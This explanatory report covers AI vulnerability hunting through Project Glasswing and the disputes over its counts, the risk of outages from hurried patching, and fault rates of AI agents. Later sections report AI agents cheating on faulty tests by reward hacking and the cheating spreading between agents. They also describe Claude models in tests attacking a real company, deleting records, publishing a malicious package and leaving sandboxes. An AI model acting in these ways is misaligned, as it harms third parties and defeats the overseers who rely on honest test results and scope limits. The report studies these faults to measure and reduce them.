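Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

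Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after one month, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws. That number comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Anthropic has not given a matching number of repairs, so the survey doesn't show how much safer the software has become.

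Outsiders can follow Anthropic's own search of open-source software more closely, because the company publishes a count of each stage. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
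| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 to maintainers without an outside review. At the latest count, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. About 28,000 other possible flaws had neither received an outside review nor gone directly to maintainers.

Some of the 88% may be recent. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%, and Anthropic pointed out that most were still within the 90 days that developers usually get before publication. It also said that patches for serious flaws took two weeks on average. That average includes only flaws that have already been patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

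Anthropic acknowledged that its vulnerability reports were adding work to an already overloaded system. Several open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were short of time, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repair their own software can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, used an AI model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

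The funding also favoured searching at first. Donations made up $4 million, or 4%, of the planned total, and the rest was credit for using the model. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching, according to TNW (2026). Credits pay for AI to write patches but not for a maintainer's time, and a person still had to review and approve every patch under the programme TNW described.

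### Disputed counts

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure" because it found only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, while the dashboard reports 629 patches. Comparing fixes with all findings is also unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 629 patches are about 12% of the 5,087 reports, which is still low but about 20 times the 0.6% that VulnCheck's numbers imply.

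Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matched another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck instead took the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. A better sign of independent discovery is VulnCheck's earlier observation that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

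Other parts of the criticism are better supported. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They decided that 19 of these, about three-quarters, were not vulnerabilities, and rated the other six as low severity. One project can't represent all 680, but each rejected report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a serious flaw.

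*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German check of the figures, points out that the dashboard and ledger cover only the open-source work. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw it found in its own product, neither list records the repair. The project's total contribution to defence could therefore be much larger than the 629 patches, or than the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic.

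Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws, which suggests that few have been useful to them so far. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number should be low for a defensive project, because its purpose is to repair flaws before anyone attacks them. We can't tell from the number what attackers would have done if they had found the same flaws first.

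### When hurried patching causes outages

AI can also amplify the harm that defenders do, because a patch sometimes stops a working system. If AI finds more flaws and the chance that a patch breaks something stays the same, failures increase with the number of patches. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. A company that installs 200 patches a year can expect an outage every five years, and one that installs 1,000 can expect one every year. This fivefold increase is hypothetical, but it isn't extreme, as one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches.

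A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. Failures disrupted Microsoft's e-mail and workplace software on 11 November, grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, and delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November, problems affected Apple, Marriott and an internal network for classified information at the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

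Only the NSA outage has a reported link to AI, and the link is indirect. AI had helped find widespread vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which led to an urgent warning in October. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had not restarted properly after the patching that followed. The agency said only that the network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

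Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. The case shows that a repair can cause trouble months later. But Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, so there is no reason to count it as a response to flaws that AI had found. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

Slower patching would reduce such failures but leave machines open to attack for longer. An owner could compare the two risks if somebody measured them:

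extra harm from waiting a day = chance of an attack that day × damage from the attack

harm avoided by testing for a day = fall in the chance of an outage × damage from the outage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's owner can install a security patch now or test it for a day first. If an attack would cost $10 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening that day, waiting costs $10,000 on average. If an outage would cost $1 million and testing lowers its chance from 2% to 0.5%, testing saves $15,000 on average, so the owner should wait. If the daily chance of attack is 0.2%, waiting costs $20,000, so the owner should install the patch at once. Faster exploits push owners towards patching immediately, but AI could also make testing first more worthwhile by making tests faster.

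Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks. This is a reason to keep human reviewers even when review is the slowest step.

### The missing comparison

Investigators chose to publish the recorded cases because they involved AI, so these cases can't show how much AI has added to cybercrime. To estimate that, we would need to know how many victims similar attackers reached over the same period without AI. For example, the extortionist who used Claude in 2025 had at least 17 victims. AI added at least seven of them if the extortionist would have robbed ten organisations without Claude, and all 17 if the extortionist would have robbed none.

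Counting every AI-assisted attack would be hard. An AI company can see what customers do in their accounts, but it can't see attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Victims may see the attack but be unable to tell whether a person or a model planned it.

Total losses are also hard to measure. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, though the figure was hard to estimate. A 1% rise would be $5 billion, almost 600 times the maximum total demanded in the extortion case, as calculated above. But an estimate this rough could easily fail to show a change of 1%, or even 10%.

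Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell related products or services. Anthropic's reports describe dangers that its own security products address, and Schneier on Security called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". VulnCheck sells a rival source of information about vulnerabilities, and Google and Amazon sell security services. These interests give the companies a reason to choose striking cases and favourable measures, though they don't make the numbers false.

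Anyone can look up a published patch or advisory, but readers have to take the 129,000 flaws in the partner survey largely on trust. For its open-source findings, Anthropic also publishes coded fingerprints before it releases the details, so outsiders can later confirm that the two match. The fingerprints don't show how serious a flaw was or whether an attacker would have found it.

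## Faults of AI agents at greater speed and scale, 2025 to 2026

The attackers in the previous section used AI to do harm on purpose. An AI agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file or cheating on a test. Developers usually report such faults as a rate, but the harm depends on the total:

faults = tasks × faults per task

An agent that makes one fault in 10,000 tasks averages one every ten days if it does 1,000 tasks a day, and 100 a day if it does a million. Suppose a new model halves the rate to one in 20,000, but users give it ten times as much work because it is faster and cheaper. Faults then rise from 100 a day to 500, even though the new model is safer on each task. Someone responsible for everything the model does therefore has to track the total number of faults, although the rate is what matters to a customer who needs one task done.

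A fault rate also depends on the unit it is measured in. Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for its Mythos 5.1 model. A completion is a single response, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one job. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a job with 200 completions has about a 2% chance of at least one such action. An agent that takes on longer jobs will therefore have more faults per job, even if its rate per response stays the same.

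### Forecasting faults too rare to show up in a test

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, but a million uses will produce about ten. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 prompts without a fault are compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 faults in a million uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from small tests. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers measured that chance for each prompt, either by collecting many answers or by reading off the model's probabilities for particular words. They found that the chance for the riskiest prompt grows in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts increases:

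−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Q(n) is the chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest of about *n* prompts. The constants *C* and *k* come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the table's invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Chance for the riskiest prompt | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6), or 1 in a million | measured |
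| 1,000 | 10^(−4), or 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models with two kinds of harmful answer. In one, the model gave information about making dangerous substances. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions by choosing to seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They generated up to 100,000 prompts for each experiment, made forecasts from a small sample and compared the forecasts with results from the rest.

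Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time for dangerous substances. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28% were wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give false reassurance. They made up 34% of the total, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

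The forecasts of the multiple-choice answers were off by an average of five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small sample had made the harmful choice the more likely one, which is the case where a forecast matters most.

Jones and colleagues mostly forecast up to about 1,000 times the size of their tests. They expect the method to extend to a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion, but did not test it that far. They also assumed that prompts in real use resemble those in the test. An efficiency gain can undermine that assumption, because people may give a cheaper model new kinds of work as well as more of the same.

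### How one cheat leads to others

The forecasts also treat every prompt as separate. Agents that work together can read one another's output, so a fault in one can change what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

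Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent that broke these rules to pass the faulty test was cheating. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

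| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. A note that an audit had overturned an acceptance also had a limited effect, reducing copying from 96% to 68%.

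In teams of four and 16 agents, a third also cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents without it.

A rough calculation shows how copying can make faults grow faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round and an automatic check accepts every cheat. In the second round, 94% of agents cheat if they have seen a cheat and 4% if they haven't. (These rates come from different experiments, so the combination is only an illustration.)

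| Team size | Chance of at least one cheat in round one | Average number of cheats in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 69% | 10.5 |

Four times as many agents produce about ten times as many cheats, because a larger team is more likely to contain a first cheat for others to copy. Team size had no such effect when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy. In teams of 256 under that condition, two of 159 agents cheated.

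Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any mark of acceptance. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a separate experiment with teams, warnings worked much less well if the cheat was already marked as accepted: 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

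In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. This comparison may overstate copying, since an agent may have cheated first and its neighbours copied it. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence of cause and effect.

Evidence is mixed on whether the habit of cheating lasts. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

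Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a test that a program could pass only by cheating, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

### Teams that check less

Splitting a job among several agents can also make the result less safe, even when none of them cheats. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided each job into parts and eight programmers wrote one part each.

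In one job, the software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. The test data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The test data included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed 16 or 17 more on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and no more than five for the remaining two. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of one agent, or of a team on a different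 job, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis software, to discover its dangerous errors and to try to fix the errors they found. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis job, but explained the recommender results much less well. Another AI model identified the behaviours from records of the agents' work. That model had information about how safe the finished software was, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

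Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. In the sepsis job, this combination raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with the single agent's 24-point advantage over that team. Catching more cases also meant paying to treat more patients. In the recommender job, one model's team remained eight points behind the single agent even with both measures.

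All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.

### More than a thousand actions without a person

Four break-ins during tests of Claude models show what a reckless agent can do when it works alone for hours. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, included a fourth. The models were told they had no Internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, as is usual in such tests.

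In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. The model also entered one company's live database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded data about its users and deleted records.

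Anthropic found two underlying faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models and did not consider either a new kind of failure.

Autonomy allowed these faults to do more damage. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, or one every 19 to 65 seconds for a run of that length. It settled on its plan after fewer than 70 actions but did not publish the package until it had taken about 1,400. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the permitted target before it turned to the real company. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended both runs before these attacks, but it would also cut short long legitimate tasks.

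Instructions may also have less effect over long runs. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of which systems the task covered, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three more steps came in between. The chance of a fault at each step can therefore depend on what the agent has already done, and multiplying a fixed chance by the number of steps doesn't account for this.

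Mythos 5 was also more reckless than other models, so having more room to act was only part of the cause. In a simulation based on the incidents, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. At its launch, however, Anthropic had rated its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether the setting was real. Jones and colleagues' forecasts would fail for the same reason if the conditions in use differed from those in the test.

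Anthropic traced part of the problem to a training choice. It had two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees had found that version much more usable. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

These incidents would barely affect an overall fault rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million and found seven such runs in total, or one in 69 million. The second rate is so much lower mainly because most of the added transcripts gave a model little or no chance to break into anything, and neither rate applies to ordinary use.

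The search was also limited to Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the Internet during tests by AISI, which had deliberately given it access.

### When behaviour improves faster than work grows

Newer models did better in similar tests. Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Anthropic's September assessment gives rates for Opus 5, also newer than Mythos 5, in two simulations. The first was based on the break-ins, and the second gave models programming jobs that they could not finish without leaving the sandbox.

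| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Growth in work that would cancel the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the first simulation | 82% | 31% | 2.6 times |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox in the second simulation | 59% | 15% | 3.9 times |

If the newer model did three times as much work, total faults of the first kind would rise by about 13%, while those of the second kind would fall by about a quarter. Lower fault rates can therefore outweigh growth in volume for some faults but not others.

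Recent price cuts alone are too small to cancel improvements of this size. According to The Decoder, Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40, so the same budget buys 25% more tokens. If customers used all the extra tokens for similar work, and the fault rate in real use fell as much as it did in the sandbox test, total faults would drop by about 90%. Mythos 5.2 is also up to 30% faster than Mythos 5.1, and new customers or longer jobs could add far more work than the price cut does.

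The rates may not carry over to real use. In the first simulation, an automated tester tried to provoke harmful actions, which probably raised the rates. In every run with a severely harmful action, a model also treated the simulated situation as fake in some way.

A rate of zero in a test doesn't rule out the fault. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the second simulation, but an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

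The harm each fault does can also change. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. A more capable agent may do more damage when it goes wrong, and people may trust it with more important work. If the number of tasks stayed the same, the average fault would have to do almost four times as much damage to cancel out an improvement like Opus 5's in the sandbox simulation.
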